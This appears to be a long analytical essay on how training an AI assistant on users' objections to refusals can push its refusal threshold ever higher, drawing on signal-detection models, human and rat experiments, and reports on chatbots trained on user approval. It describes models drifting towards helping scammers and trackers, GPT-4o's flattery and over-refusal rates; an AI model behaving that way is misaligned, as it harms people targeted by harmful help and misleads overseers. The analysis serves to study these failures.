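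Suppose the assistant learns the opposite lesson from the other group of objectors and starts treating requests for fake bank messages and hidden tracking apps as ordinary. The hit rate falls to 69.1%, and the false refusal rate does not change. Then d′ = 2.5 and c is again 0.75, but the total cost is about 9,000.

The same rise in c can therefore accompany a better assistant or a much worse one, depending on whether the training method can separate justified objections from unjustified ones. Even if it can, objections only provide information about requests the assistant refused, so they improve its handling of benign requests but not of the harmful requests it failed to refuse.

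Better sensitivity can also hide a bad drift. If d′ rose from 3 to 3.4 while c went from 0.5 to 1.0, the total harm from errors would stay roughly the same, and the developer might conclude that little had changed. With the threshold in the right place, the same improvement in sensitivity would have reduced that harm considerably.

### When objection rates and step sizes vary

The running example assumes that 20% of refused users object, regardless of the threshold or what they asked for. If people with harmful requests never objected, there would be about 450 objections at c = 0.5, 123 at 1.0, 27 at 1.5 and 5 at 2.0. The threshold would still have no resting point, but at δ = 0.001, moving it from 1.5 to 2.0 would take about 5 million requests, nine times as many as before. How often correctly refused users object is therefore one of the most useful things a developer could find out, and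 doing so requires only a review of the objections already received.

The mix of requests may change as well. If a more permissive reputation tripled the share of harmful requests to 3%, the assistant would get 535 objections at c = 1.0 instead of 261, so the drift would be about twice as fast. Complaints would also fall much less than if only the refusal threshold changed.

The objection-only equation leaves out complaints about answers, which could slow the drift or even reverse it. If training registers only whether users are unhappy, and they complain about 20% of refusals and 17% of answers, the pressure towards answering is about 15% of what it would be if nobody complained about answers. If users complained more about answers than about refusals, perhaps because the assistant handled borderline requests badly, training would favour refusing.

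Fixed steps are a convenience too. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* replaces them with steps that shrink as the threshold moves further in the same direction, because this reproduces where the thresholds of laboratory animals tend to settle. Applied to objections, its formula makes the upward step

δ_max / (1 + e^(c/a))

where δ_max is the largest possible step and a determines how quickly the steps shrink. With a = 0.7, the value used in one of its illustrations, the step at c = 2.0 is about a sixth of the step at c = 0.5. Since objections are also rarer there, the drift would be less than a fiftieth as fast. It still wouldn't stop, since the step never reaches zero.

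The size of the step may also depend on how sure the learner was. *Comparisons of some learning models for response bias in signal detection* (Friedman, Carterette and colleagues, 1968) describes two models in which feedback moves a listener's bias when the listener was unsure whether there had been a tone. In one model, the bias also moves when feedback contradicts something the listener was certain of, while in the other the listener ignores the contradiction.

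A training method can treat an angry reply to an obviously correct refusal as an important correction or as noise. Direct preference optimisation is closer to the first, since it corrects a model most strongly where the model disagrees most with the preferred choice. If such refusals are labelled as bad in the data, the clearest correct refusals could produce some of the largest training updates.

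A developer can also undo the slowdown without meaning to. Suppose each update uses 500 objections to refusals, however long they take to collect, or gives rare objections extra weight to keep the training data balanced. At δ = 0.001, every update then raises c by 0.5. The threshold no longer slows down from one update to the next, and the training data no longer shows that complaints are becoming rarer, which might have been a useful warning.

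### If silence counts as approval

The equation leaves out users who don't react, but some training processes include them. Leaving them out may matter more than any of the equation's other assumptions, because silent users are so numerous.

Suppose each user's silence counts as approval of whatever the assistant did, with a hundredth of the weight of an objection. At c = 0.5 the assistant answers about 96,900 requests. If all of those users stay silent, they push the threshold up as much as 969 objections would. The 2,475 refused users who don't object push it down by the equivalent of 25 objections. With the 619 real objections added, the net upward push is equivalent to about 1,560 objections, two and a half times the push from the real objections alone.

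The drift also slows much less than it did when silence was ignored. At c = 2.0 there are only 66 real objections, but the silent approval of answers is stronger than ever, so the total pressure is still about 1,060, or two thirds of its initial strength. With silence ignored, it would have fallen to about a tenth. In effect, the assistant has returned to the runaway rule that learns from apparent successes, except that it now also counts missed harms as successes.

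### A threshold that starts too strict

Whether the drift does damage depends on where the threshold starts. At c = 0, the invented assistant refuses about 6,600 benign users per 100,000 requests, and its total cost is about 8,100. Users object roughly 1,500 times per 100,000 requests. At δ = 0.001, these objections raise the threshold to 0.5 after about 53,000 requests, and the cost falls to its minimum of about 5,700. This drift would benefit a developer who had begun with deliberately cautious safeguards.

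The threshold then keeps rising and reaches 1.1 after roughly another 175,000 requests, which brings the total cost back to 8,100. The assistant refuses about 460 benign users, down from 6,600, but lets through 345 harmful requests, up from 67. Dong and colleagues similarly found that the effect of training models to act more readily depended on the starting point. Accuracy rose when a model had been too reluctant to act and fell when it had been too ready.

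Nothing in the objections changes when the threshold passes 0.5. They keep becoming less frequent, and the users who send them still want the same thing.

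## Comparing the prediction with experiments on people and animals

The drift equation predicts that an assistant that gets feedback only on its refusals will refuse less and less, and that its threshold will never settle. Psychologists have tested versions of both predictions on people and animals, mostly with simple tasks such as hearing a faint tone or recognising a word seen earlier. Answering "yes, there was a tone" or "yes, that word is old" corresponds to refusing a request. The results support the first prediction much better than the second.

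### When one kind of error gets no feedback

Han (2008) ran the closest test in *The Characteristics and Neural Substrates of Feedback-Based Decision Process in Recognition Memory*. Before each of four memory tests, 34 students studied 100 words. They then saw those words mixed with 100 new ones and judged each word old or new. In the first two tests, a message after each answer told them whether they were right, except that one group got no message after a miss (calling an old word new) and the other got none after a false alarm (calling a new word old). Nobody got feedback in the last two tests. The next table gives each group's average threshold, c. A higher c means fewer "old" answers.

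| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3, no feedback | Test 4, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback on misses | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| No feedback on false alarms | 0.04 | −0.09 | −0.15 | 0.00 |

The first group was in roughly the assistant's position, and it was less willing to say "old" in all four tests. In the second test, it recognised 59% of the old words and mistook 16% of the new ones for old, compared with 74% and 33% in the other group. The two groups were about equally good at telling old words from new, so the difference was mainly in the threshold. This difference lasted for two tests after the feedback ended.

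Han didn't measure these students' thresholds beforehand, so how far each group moved is uncertain. Students in another of Han's experiments, who got truthful feedback on every answer, had average thresholds between 0.06 and 0.13, which suggests the two groups moved in opposite directions. However, the first group's threshold rose only slightly between the first two tests, and 400 answers are too few to show whether it would have kept rising.

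These students could have worked out that a blank screen meant a mistake, because a correct answer always got a message. Their thresholds moved anyway, which suggests that they were avoiding the word "incorrect" more than thinking about what a blank screen meant. Han gives a similar explanation, that the students accepted more blank screens to see fewer negative messages.

Smillie, Quek and Dalgleish (2014), in *The Impact of Asymmetric Partial Feedback on Response-Bias*, found the same kind of effect in three experiments, where incomplete feedback mainly changed the threshold. In the first, people listened for a sound under four schedules that gave feedback on only some outcomes. The second applied the same schedules to simulated participants who weighed several attributes in each choice. The third gave people a similar choice task, with feedback like that in hiring.

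Smillie and colleagues explain this by supposing that people try to be as accurate as possible but can judge their accuracy only from the feedback they get. If the assistant in the running example got truthful feedback only on its refusals, raising c from 0.5 to 1.5 would nearly triple the share of refusals marked correct, but the additional missed harms would never appear in the feedback.

Hoglund and Feth, in *Impact of incomplete feedback on response bias*, describe similar results from people listening for a tone in noise. Listeners moved towards an unbiased threshold when they received complete feedback, but remained biased to varying degrees when feedback was incomplete. In one of the incomplete conditions, they received feedback only after "yes" answers, which corresponds to a model receiving feedback only after refusals.

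### When the feedback is wrong

Objections are often wrong as well as one-sided. Friedman and colleagues tested the effect of wrong feedback on 330 students, who each judged whether a tone was present in each of 350 intervals of noise. The 22 groups of students differed in how loud the tone was, how often it occurred, and what feedback followed. The researchers led every student who got feedback to believe it was correct.

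In one condition, half of the intervals contained the tone, but the feedback reported only half of those tones, so listeners were told of a tone in 25% of intervals. They became about as reluctant to say "yes" as listeners who got truthful feedback and had a tone in 25% of intervals. In a condition with the opposite error, the feedback reported a tone in 75% of intervals, and listeners became about as ready to say "yes" as those who got truthful feedback and had a tone in 75%. Their bias depended on how often the feedback reported a tone, whether or not the reports were true.

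This supports the earlier argument that a training process that accepts every objection as correct will behave as though harm were rarer than it is. But Friedman and colleagues gave feedback after every interval, including those where the listener had said "no", and the listeners' biases settled, so their experiment is evidence about false feedback and not about a threshold that keeps moving.

One of the two models by Friedman and colleagues described earlier explained the results better than the other. In that model, the listener's bias moves even when feedback contradicts a judgment the listener was certain of.

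False feedback also shifts thresholds when it is only occasional. Han gave 30 students a memory test and marked about 70% of one type of error as correct. By the second test, students who had misses marked correct had a threshold of 0.26, compared with −0.07 for those who had false alarms marked correct, and a clear gap remained through two tests without feedback. *Striatal prediction errors support dynamic control of declarative memory decisions* reports a similar shift in 19 people who took a memory test in a brain scanner. When about 70% of their false alarms were marked correct, they became more willing to say "old". Truthful feedback typically has no such effect on memory tests.

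Han's evidence that even less false feedback can lower the threshold is weaker. In that experiment, students received a false "correct" only for false alarms they had made with high confidence, about 8% of all false alarms. The average threshold fell from 0.02 to −0.13 over three tests. But the hit rate barely changed while the false alarm rate rose from 23% to 34%, which suggests worse sensitivity. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from those average rates, fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, so poorer memory could explain at least part of the fall in the threshold.

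In an earlier experiment, Han had marked every error of one type as correct, so one of the two answers never led to "incorrect". Four students reported that the feedback seemed inaccurate for one kind of answer. By the last test, their d′ averaged only 0.22 and they were answering in about half a second. Han concluded that they had stopped trying to remember the words and simply pressed the key that was never marked incorrect. An assistant trained only on objections to refusals could likewise avoid all negative feedback by answering every request.

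### People who fill in the missing outcomes

One well-known result seems to contradict this. In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) found that people who had learned from selective feedback performed no worse than others. In their account, called constructivist coding, people store the outcomes they see and reconstruct the missing ones from what they know about the task. For example, a manager who rejects an applicant may remember the applicant as someone who would have done badly, although nobody found out.

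Such reconstruction can keep a threshold in place, depending on what people assume. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, simulated a learner that finds out whether it was right only after saying "yes". After each "no", the learner assumes some probability p that it missed a signal. Both real and assumed errors move its threshold.

If p is 0, the learner treats every "no" as right, so only false alarms move the threshold, which rises until almost none are left. If p is 1, the learner treats every "no" as wrong and becomes far too ready to say "yes". At values in between, the assumed misses can balance the false alarms. With full feedback, the same simulated learner found the best threshold without assuming anything.

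In the running example, suppose the assistant assumed that a fixed share of the requests it answered were missed harms, and gave each the same weight as an objection. It would have to assume a share of about 0.64% to keep its threshold at 0.5. The true share at that threshold is only 0.16%, and if the assistant assumed that figure, its threshold would rise to about 1.3 before settling. So even a fairly accurate guess about unseen harm would stop the drift in the wrong place, though much sooner than no guess at all.

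According to Ghaffarzadegan, the 64 participants in Elwin and colleagues' experiment underestimated how common the signals were, and in most studies where feedback arrives only after a "yes", people say "yes" too rarely. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on hiring, suggests that managers probably assume their rejections were correct, so they count many apparent successes and become overconfident in their judgement.

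*Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) compared full feedback with feedback only after "yes" at three base rates. Full feedback gave the best performance, but the difference was small after 300 learning trials. When half or four fifths of the cases were signals, people with feedback only after "yes" said "yes" less often. At those base rates, another group, given what the researchers call partial feedback, did nearly as well as the full-feedback group. Which decisions get feedback therefore seems to matter more than the amount of feedback.

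When only a fifth of the cases were signals, however, both groups ended up saying "yes" about equally often. This exception matters because harmful requests are rare. Participants who got feedback only after "yes" took longer to reach that level, so they may have started out saying "yes" too often and still been correcting that when the experiment ended. If so, one-sided feedback was helping them, as it helps an assistant that starts out too strict. Alternatively, rare signals may protect people from the shift. But 20% is still 20 times the base rate in the running example, so the result doesn't settle what would happen there.

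Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. A threshold can move some way with little effect on accuracy. In a task with equal numbers of signals and non-signals, a d′ of 1 and errors that count equally, raising the threshold by 0.3 from its best position lowers the share of correct answers only from 69.1% to 68.4%. A small experiment would probably miss that difference. In the running example, however, a shift of the same size, from c = 0.5 to 0.8, raises the total cost by about 11%. So finding no loss of performance in a laboratory doesn't mean that the threshold stayed still, or that the same shift would be harmless for an assistant.

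The other difference is how people respond to missing feedback. Elwin and colleagues' participants tried to work out the missing outcomes. Han's students had enough information to do the same, but they mostly seem to have learned which answer drew the unpleasant message. Training on objections resembles Han's experiment, because each objection makes refusals less likely and the update includes no estimate of the harms that nobody reported.

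### Rats and the size of the steps

Stüttgen and colleagues tested the step rules behind the drift equation more directly than any of the experiments on people. Four rats heard one of two sounds and poked their noses into the left or right port to show which they had heard. Correct choices sometimes earned a drop of water, and wrong ones led to a four-second pause in the dark. The researchers made water more likely for one correct choice than for the other, and changed these probabilities every five sessions. All four rats came to favour the port where correct choices were more likely to earn water.

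The researchers then fitted three models to the rats' choices. In each model, the threshold moves by a fixed step and gradually returns towards the midpoint.

| The threshold moves after | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewarded choices | Right direction, but it often predicted thresholds further from the midpoint than the rats' own |
| Unrewarded choices | By far the worst fit |
| Both | The best fit, but only if a failure made the rat more likely to repeat it |

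The third model's fit was misleading. The researchers think it only reflected the rats' habit of returning to their favourite port even after it had given no reward. When they used the fitted model to simulate new choices, the results didn't resemble the rats' choices.

They had more success with a model based on the matching law, an old finding that animals divide their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each choice has brought. In this model, the rat's preference depends on the ratio between recent rewards for the two choices. The model predicted fairly well where the thresholds settled, and for three of the four rats it fit the trial-by-trial data better than the reward-only model did. But it adapted too slowly when the rewards changed, and it did not match one rat's behaviour in the first experiment.

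These results count against the drift equation, which moves the threshold only after errors that someone reports. A rat that learned only from its errors wouldn't have responded to the unequal rewards, because wrong choices never earned water on either side. The researchers note that learning from errors is widely thought to describe people well, so the rule may suit only some learners. We can't assume it works for a new kind of learner such as a language model.

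The drift equation adds up individual pushes, so half as many objections produce half as much movement. Under the matching law, only the ratio would matter, so halving all feedback would leave the resting point unchanged, and an assistant with few complaints could end up as lenient as one with many. The rats' thresholds were indeed similar whether rewards were frequent or sparse, although the researchers didn't set out to test this.

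Both accounts still agree on the direction of the drift. If all the feedback favours answering, the ratio favours answering without limit. The rat results cast doubt on the predicted speed, such as the 129,000 requests needed to go from 0.5 to 1.0, and on exactly where the threshold settles when some missed harms are reported. Those figures are best read as consequences of a simple rule that rats, at least, don't follow.

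### When targets become rare

Harmful requests are rare, and rarity alone can move people's thresholds in either direction. People searching simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives missed a much larger fraction of them when the share of bags with weapons fell from 50% to 2%. But when blue dots became rare in a series of blue and purple dots, people started calling more of the ambiguous dots blue.

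Lyu, Levari and colleagues showed in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021) that feedback could explain the difference. They analysed the judgements of 51 people, who each saw two series of 600 dots, one with feedback after every answer and one without. In both series, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% without warning after the first 200 dots. People became less willing to call a dot blue when they got feedback and more willing when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed.

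The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how rarely they are saying "blue" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. In the running example, 93% of the errors are false refusals, so the threshold would rise from 0.5 for the same reason, even if someone reported every missed harm.

A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave the same result when people received feedback. Without feedback, people became more willing to report the rare shape unless they had already done the version with feedback, in which case they kept the cautious threshold they had learned. This agrees with Han's finding that a threshold learned from feedback can persist after the feedback stops.

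If 1% of the requests in a sample are harmful and nobody checks the labels, the people labelling them may gradually start calling borderline requests harmful. The opposite could happen if someone regularly points out their mistakes, because most of those mistakes will be false alarms. Coloured dots are much simpler than requests, but Lyu and colleagues note that earlier work also found the first effect with threatening faces and unethical research proposals.

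People also tend to move their thresholds less than they should. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015) had 112 students study pictures of computer-generated people and later try to pick them out from others who looked much the same. Average d′ was just 0.13, so memory barely helped the students, and their results depended almost entirely on where they set their thresholds.

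In some blocks, the researchers told students that 70% of the people were old and that they should say "old" whenever they were unsure. In other blocks, only 30% were old and the advice was reversed. For the 70% blocks, the formula for the best threshold gives about −6.4 if both errors count equally, which means saying "old" to practically everyone. A second version cast the students as a security patrol and stressed how bad one kind of mistake would be. In both versions, the students kept making the mistakes they were supposed to avoid, and feedback reduced these only moderately. In a later experiment without pictures to study beforehand, many participants still made them.

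Kantner and colleagues conclude that people rely on the evidence in front of them even when they can see that it is useless. They quote an older explanation that people dislike giving the same answer every time, perhaps because it doesn't feel like doing the task responsibly.

### What changes when the learner is a model

The argument about one-sided evidence doesn't depend on human psychology. Ghaffarzadegan's simulated learner had no memory for words and no dislike of bad news, but its threshold kept rising once it counted every "no" as correct. The same reasoning applies to an assistant trained only on objections to refusals.

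People's prior knowledge may protect them from the effects of missing feedback. An experienced manager knows that some rejected applicants would have done well, and can allow for it. A language model may also have learned that some people lie about whose phone they want to track. But an update computed from objections doesn't use that knowledge unless the developer adds a step that does, such as having a model look for missed harms among the answered requests.

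A model also doesn't share people's reluctance to give the same answer every time. The students Kantner and colleagues studied held back from extreme thresholds even when those were best, and a similar reluctance may have limited the shifts in Han's experiments. The closest counterpart in training is a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model, and the developer chooses how strong to make it. Small shifts in people are therefore weak evidence that shifts in models will be small.

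The rats and an AI assistant also differ in how long past experience affects them. In the matching-law model fitted to the rats, a reward lost half its influence within 41 to 72 trials, so new experience could quickly replace old. An assistant's parameters don't change between updates, so a shift caused by one month's objections will still be there a year later unless further training reverses it.

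## Comparing the prediction with language models trained on user reactions

The most direct test of the drift equation would be to train an assistant only on objections to refusals for several rounds and measure H and FA after each one. The closest studies each cover only part of this. In one, researchers measured a reward model instead of an assistant. In others, researchers trained chatbots on several rewards at once, or ran many rounds of training on tasks unrelated to harmful requests. None of these studies tracked d′ and c through repeated rounds of objection-only training, so they can support or weaken parts of the prediction but can't confirm all of it.

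### How 572 labels changed a reward model

When Peng and colleagues corrected unjustified complaints about refusals, they changed only about 572 of roughly 186,000 labels. To test whether the correction mattered, they trained the smaller of their two reward models again without it, keeping everything else the same. They then gave both versions pairs of replies from a standard test, in which the correct choice was a refusal if the request was sensitive and a helpful answer if it was harmless.

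With the correction, the reward model preferred the refusal for 90.4% of the sensitive requests and the answer for 72.0% of the harmless ones. Without it, the figures were 28.5% and 97.0%. Leaving 0.3% of the labels uncorrected was enough to make the model usually favour answering, even for sensitive requests.

We can convert these figures to d′ and c by counting a preference for refusing a sensitive request as a hit and a preference for refusing a harmless one as a false alarm. This assumes that the worse reply to each harmless request was a refusal. The researchers also tested a second step, which relabelled some unclear follow-ups as approval when the user had reacted positively to a nearby reply on the same subject. The next table covers all four combinations and includes d′ and c for each.

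| Steps used in preparing the labels | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 90.4% | 28.0% | 1.89 | −0.36 |
| Inferred approval only | 28.5% | 3.0% | 1.31 | 1.22 |
| Corrected complaints only | 68.3% | 22.5% | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Neither | 39.7% | 4.5% | 1.43 | 0.98 |

Without the correction, the threshold was about 1.6 higher. For comparison, Gupta and Tanwisuth found an average gap of 0.25 between "refuse" and "answer" system prompts. Sensitivity was about 0.6 lower, which makes sense if a complaint about a correct refusal teaches the model something false about the request, for example that a fake bank message is an ordinary thing to ask for.

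The 572 mistaken labels may have had such a large effect because refusals are rare. They make up under 1% of replies in WildChat, the collection these labels came from. If the same was true of the 186,000 graded replies, fewer than 1,860 were refusals, and the mistaken labels covered at least three in ten of those refusals. Much of the reward model's training data on refusals would then have come from people who were wrong to complain.

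The model's scores on other subjects hardly changed. Accuracy without the correction went from 79.3% to 80.0% on chat, from 75.6% to 74.6% on mathematics and from 65.8% to 64.8% on code. A team that tested only those subjects would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The effect of inferring approval is harder to interpret. With uncorrected complaints, adding the inferred approval raised c from 0.98 to 1.22, as we would expect if extra approval mostly rewards answers. But it lowered c from 0.14 to −0.36 when the complaints were corrected. The published table gives one result per version and no margins of error, so some of these differences may be due to chance, although chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap of 1.6.

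This result supports one step in the prediction, that unjustified objections lead a reward model to undervalue refusals. It also addresses the concern that the drift equation leaves out complaints about answers. Peng and colleagues' data included many such complaints and some praise, and the mistaken complaints about refusals still had a large effect.

The next link, from the reward model to the assistant, is less certain. A reward model compares two finished replies, while an assistant writes its own, and other parts of its training may make it refuse more. Peng and colleagues used their reward model to train an assistant, but the improvements they highlight are in mathematics, following instructions and creative writing. The experiment also compares two ways of cleaning the same data, so it doesn't show where a model's threshold was before it learned from users.

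A higher refusal threshold isn't always worse. Suppose an assistant had the reward model's hit and false-alarm rates, and 1% of its requests were harmful. If a missed harm counted as 22 false refusals, its errors per 100,000 requests would be equivalent to about 29,800 false refusals with the correction and about 18,700 without it. The total is higher with the correction because the assistant would refuse 28% of benign users. The correction would be better only if a missed harm counted at least 40 times as much as a false refusal. This calculation probably understates the value of the correction, because harmless requests in safety tests tend to look more suspicious than ordinary ones. Still, the experiment gives much better evidence that the threshold moved than that the move was harmful.

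### Chatbots trained to earn hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta trained assistants on users' heart reactions and tested them with real users. These assistants learned from approval rather than objections, but the effects can be similar because users seldom send hearts after a refusal.

The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. All three used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million user prompts. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more of them, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the 28% increase amounts to roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 replies.

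Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts. The scores came from a model trained to detect harmful replies, so the drop suggests that the assistant gave more harmful help. That fits either a rising refusal threshold or a loss of sensitivity. More generally, Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness rose together, while hearts and safety tended to move in opposite directions.

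Safety fell even though it had its own reward and a penalty discouraged the model from moving too far from its starting point. But it fell by about the same amount at both heart weights, while helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. The drift equation predicts that a stronger push towards answering will move the threshold further, so either the safety reward stopped the threshold from moving after an initial shift, or something other than the threshold lowered the scores.

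The assistant could also earn users' approval in easier ways than answering harmful requests. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, and when heart reactions were given too much weight, the model began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". In the drift equation, an objection can only move the threshold, but a real model trained to please users might instead become warmer or apologise more, and some of the pressure from objections would then not affect what it refuses.

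Han and colleagues also suggest using the heart predictor to block the release of any chatbot version that would earn fewer hearts, alongside separate checks for safety and accuracy. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 (where 1 is perfect) with the change in hearts each version received. If two candidate versions were identical except that one refused more scammers, the stricter one would probably score slightly lower. If the developer repeatedly chose the version that users liked better, the refusal threshold could rise without any training on users' reactions.

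### Why another Meta team avoided direct training on user signals

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict user reactions, including thumbs-up, thumbs-down, hearts and whether the user would continue the conversation. They concluded that these predictors were unsuitable as direct training targets, for reasons that also apply to refusals.

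Users often gave no thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the final answer. The predictor therefore scored long answers higher than questions. When a request is borderline, asking what it is for can be a sensible alternative to refusing or answering immediately. Training a model to get thumbs-ups would encourage it to answer without asking.

The predictors also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. Someone who is angry about a refusal may still be angry when the next reply arrives, so that reply could get a low rating because of the refusal. The balance of positive and negative reactions also varied widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could do well just by recognising the type of conversation. If refusals are concentrated in a few topics, their low ratings may partly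 reflect the topic, and the drift could differ greatly between topics.

A reward model trained on user traffic rated the twelfth version's replies as better more than 70% of the time, but people engaged with that version less. After that failure, Nie and colleagues used the reward model's predictions only as an extra score when selecting training examples.

They later found that correcting a reward model may not be enough to stop an unwanted habit from growing. They removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer affect the score. Over 120 training steps, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Refusals might likewise keep falling after the reward model is corrected if the training conversations come mostly from an assistant that had already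 become permissive. This is speculation, because the experiment tested only emojis.

In the same project, false refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% of benign requests to under 5% across the 15 versions, although they rose temporarily in between. On the company's internal traffic, where people mildly challenged the model in some tests, the false refusal rate rose above 30% in the fifth and sixth versions and ended at around 20%.

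A fall in the false-refusal rate from 20% to 5% lowers z(FA) by 0.8. If d′ stayed the same, z(H) also fell by 0.8, which would reduce a hit rate of 95% to 80%. If the hit rate stayed at 95%, d′ rose by 0.8 and c by 0.4, and no more harmful requests got through than before. The false-refusal figures fit both explanations equally well.

The feedback behind this improvement was better than users' complaints, because trained annotators judged whether each refusal was false. Their tasks changed over time, but the two core questions were always whether a reply was a false refusal and whether it was a stock phrase that the model kept repeating. The feedback was still one-sided, because neither core question covers whether the model answered something it should have refused. Meta handled safety through separate procedures, so it wasn't relying on these questions alone. Nie and colleagues describe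 the process as self-correcting, because feedback on false refusals pulls an over-cautious version back. On its own, though, that feedback could correct a model that refused too often but not one that refused too rarely.

### Months of learning from polite customers

None of these experiments measured whether small mistakes in feedback build up when a model keeps learning from them. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with very small language models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained at night on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted. The next day it started from the updated version. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated "lives", most lasting two weeks and some up to a year.

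The study concerned success at shopping and customer service, not refusals of harmful requests, and all the users were simulated. It is relevant here because users approved of bad outcomes. In one set of experiments, a separate model judged success from only the request and the user's reaction. Another set used the true outcome of the task instead.

In the customer-service experiment, the agent changed bookings and orders in a database that the customer couldn't see. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent failed to complete the task, the customer thanked it, and the judge accepted the attempt with 99% confidence. Across all the lives that learned from reactions in this experiment, 80% of the lessons came from failures the customer had thanked the agent for. The judge had understood the customers correctly, but the customers didn't know that the agent had failed.

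The same mismatch was present before any training. On airline tasks, the judge found clear approval after 30% of the failures and only 6% of the successes. In some of those tasks, the right response was to refuse what the customer wanted. Kongsilp didn't analyse refusals separately, but successes may have drawn so little approval partly because customers have little reason to thank an agent that refuses them.

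After 30 days, the three larger models that learned from reactions had fallen from 23% to 4% on the combined tests. On airline tasks they dropped from 25% to 2%, while those that learned from true outcomes improved from 28% to 35%. The models trained on true outcomes also got worse overall, from 23% to 13%, so repeated training seems to have done some damage even when every lesson was correct. With three lives in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance.

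The shopping experiments had more lives and a stronger pattern. Across 97 lives, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower after two weeks (ρ = −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Kongsilp points out that the correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. Including lives judged by the true outcome also strengthened it, because they had no failed lessons and all ended with high scores. Without those lives, the correlation was −0.61.

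Comparing the first night avoids most of the circularity, because all the models started at about the same level. Of 20 lives judged on users' reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with a score between 0 and 3 out of 100. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything.

In these collapses, one polite "thank you for trying" could do more damage than weeks of later lessons could repair, whereas the drift equation assumes that each piece of feedback moves the threshold by the same small step. A large assistant trained on millions of examples should be less fragile than a tiny model that learned from at most six lessons on its first night. But the step size δ probably isn't constant for large models either, and early updates may matter more than later ones.

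Drift from objections slows as refusals become rarer, but when a model learns from users who praise its failures, each lesson makes further failures more likely, which can lead to more praise. An assistant that learned from users who thanked it for harmful help might therefore drift faster as it became more permissive, much as it would if it treated silence as approval.

Finally, training on one subject affected performance on others. Kongsilp trained the customer-service models on airline and retail tasks but also tested them on phone-plan support. In all six lives that learned from true outcomes, the phone-support score fell, from about 32% to between 10% and 12% on average. This makes it more plausible that objections to refused coding questions could change how an assistant handles questions about viruses. The tests were small, though, and Kongsilp ran no customer-service lives without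 training for comparison.

### Changes in assistants already on the market

Public assistants become stricter or more lenient for many reasons, and users can rarely tell whether a change was a company's decision or drift. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 comes closest to a documented case of drift, although it involved flattery rather than refusals.

According to OpenAI, the update combined a reward based on thumbs ratings with changes to the model's memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably made the problem worse. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

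OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Most of its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company had no launch test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reactions. It therefore relied on user approval both to help train the model and in deciding to release it. A trial judged by complaints would likewise be poor at detecting a model that refused too little.

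OpenAI noticed the flattery within two days of completing the release, changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback the next day. Flattery is easy to spot because it turns up in ordinary conversations and annoys people. If the update had instead made the model slightly more willing to help people hide tracking apps, user reactions would have given much less warning. The case shows that unintended behaviour can get through training and testing on user approval. It doesn't show that a refusal threshold moved, because OpenAI doesn't mention any change in refusals in its account.

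Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 deliberately. Goldman reports that most of the June 2026 criticism concerned hidden limits on help with AI development, not the number of harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, did comment on the blocking. He wrote that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoped the company would tune them over time. But the company didn't need complaints to learn that its safeguards were too broad, because an Anthropic executive had acknowledged on launch day that the model would block some benign requests at first.

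In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing benign uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and tested it on harmful requests before release. Rerouted biology requests fell by about 85% as a result, according to the announcement, which describes the effect on harmful requests but gives no figure for it.

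An example shows why that missing number matters. Suppose the original classifier blocked 90% of benign biology requests and 99% of harmful ones, and nearly all the requests it blocked were benign. An 85% reduction would bring the false-alarm rate down to 13.5%. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold, the hit rate would have fallen to about 48%. To keep the hit rate at 99%, sensitivity (d′) would have had to rise from about 1.0 to 3.4. Anthropic describes both kinds of change. Its diagram shows a boundary that blocks less benign content, and it writes that the classifier had become better at telling benign from risky requests. If the classifier still catches most harmful requests, as the company says, better sensitivity must account for much of the improvement.

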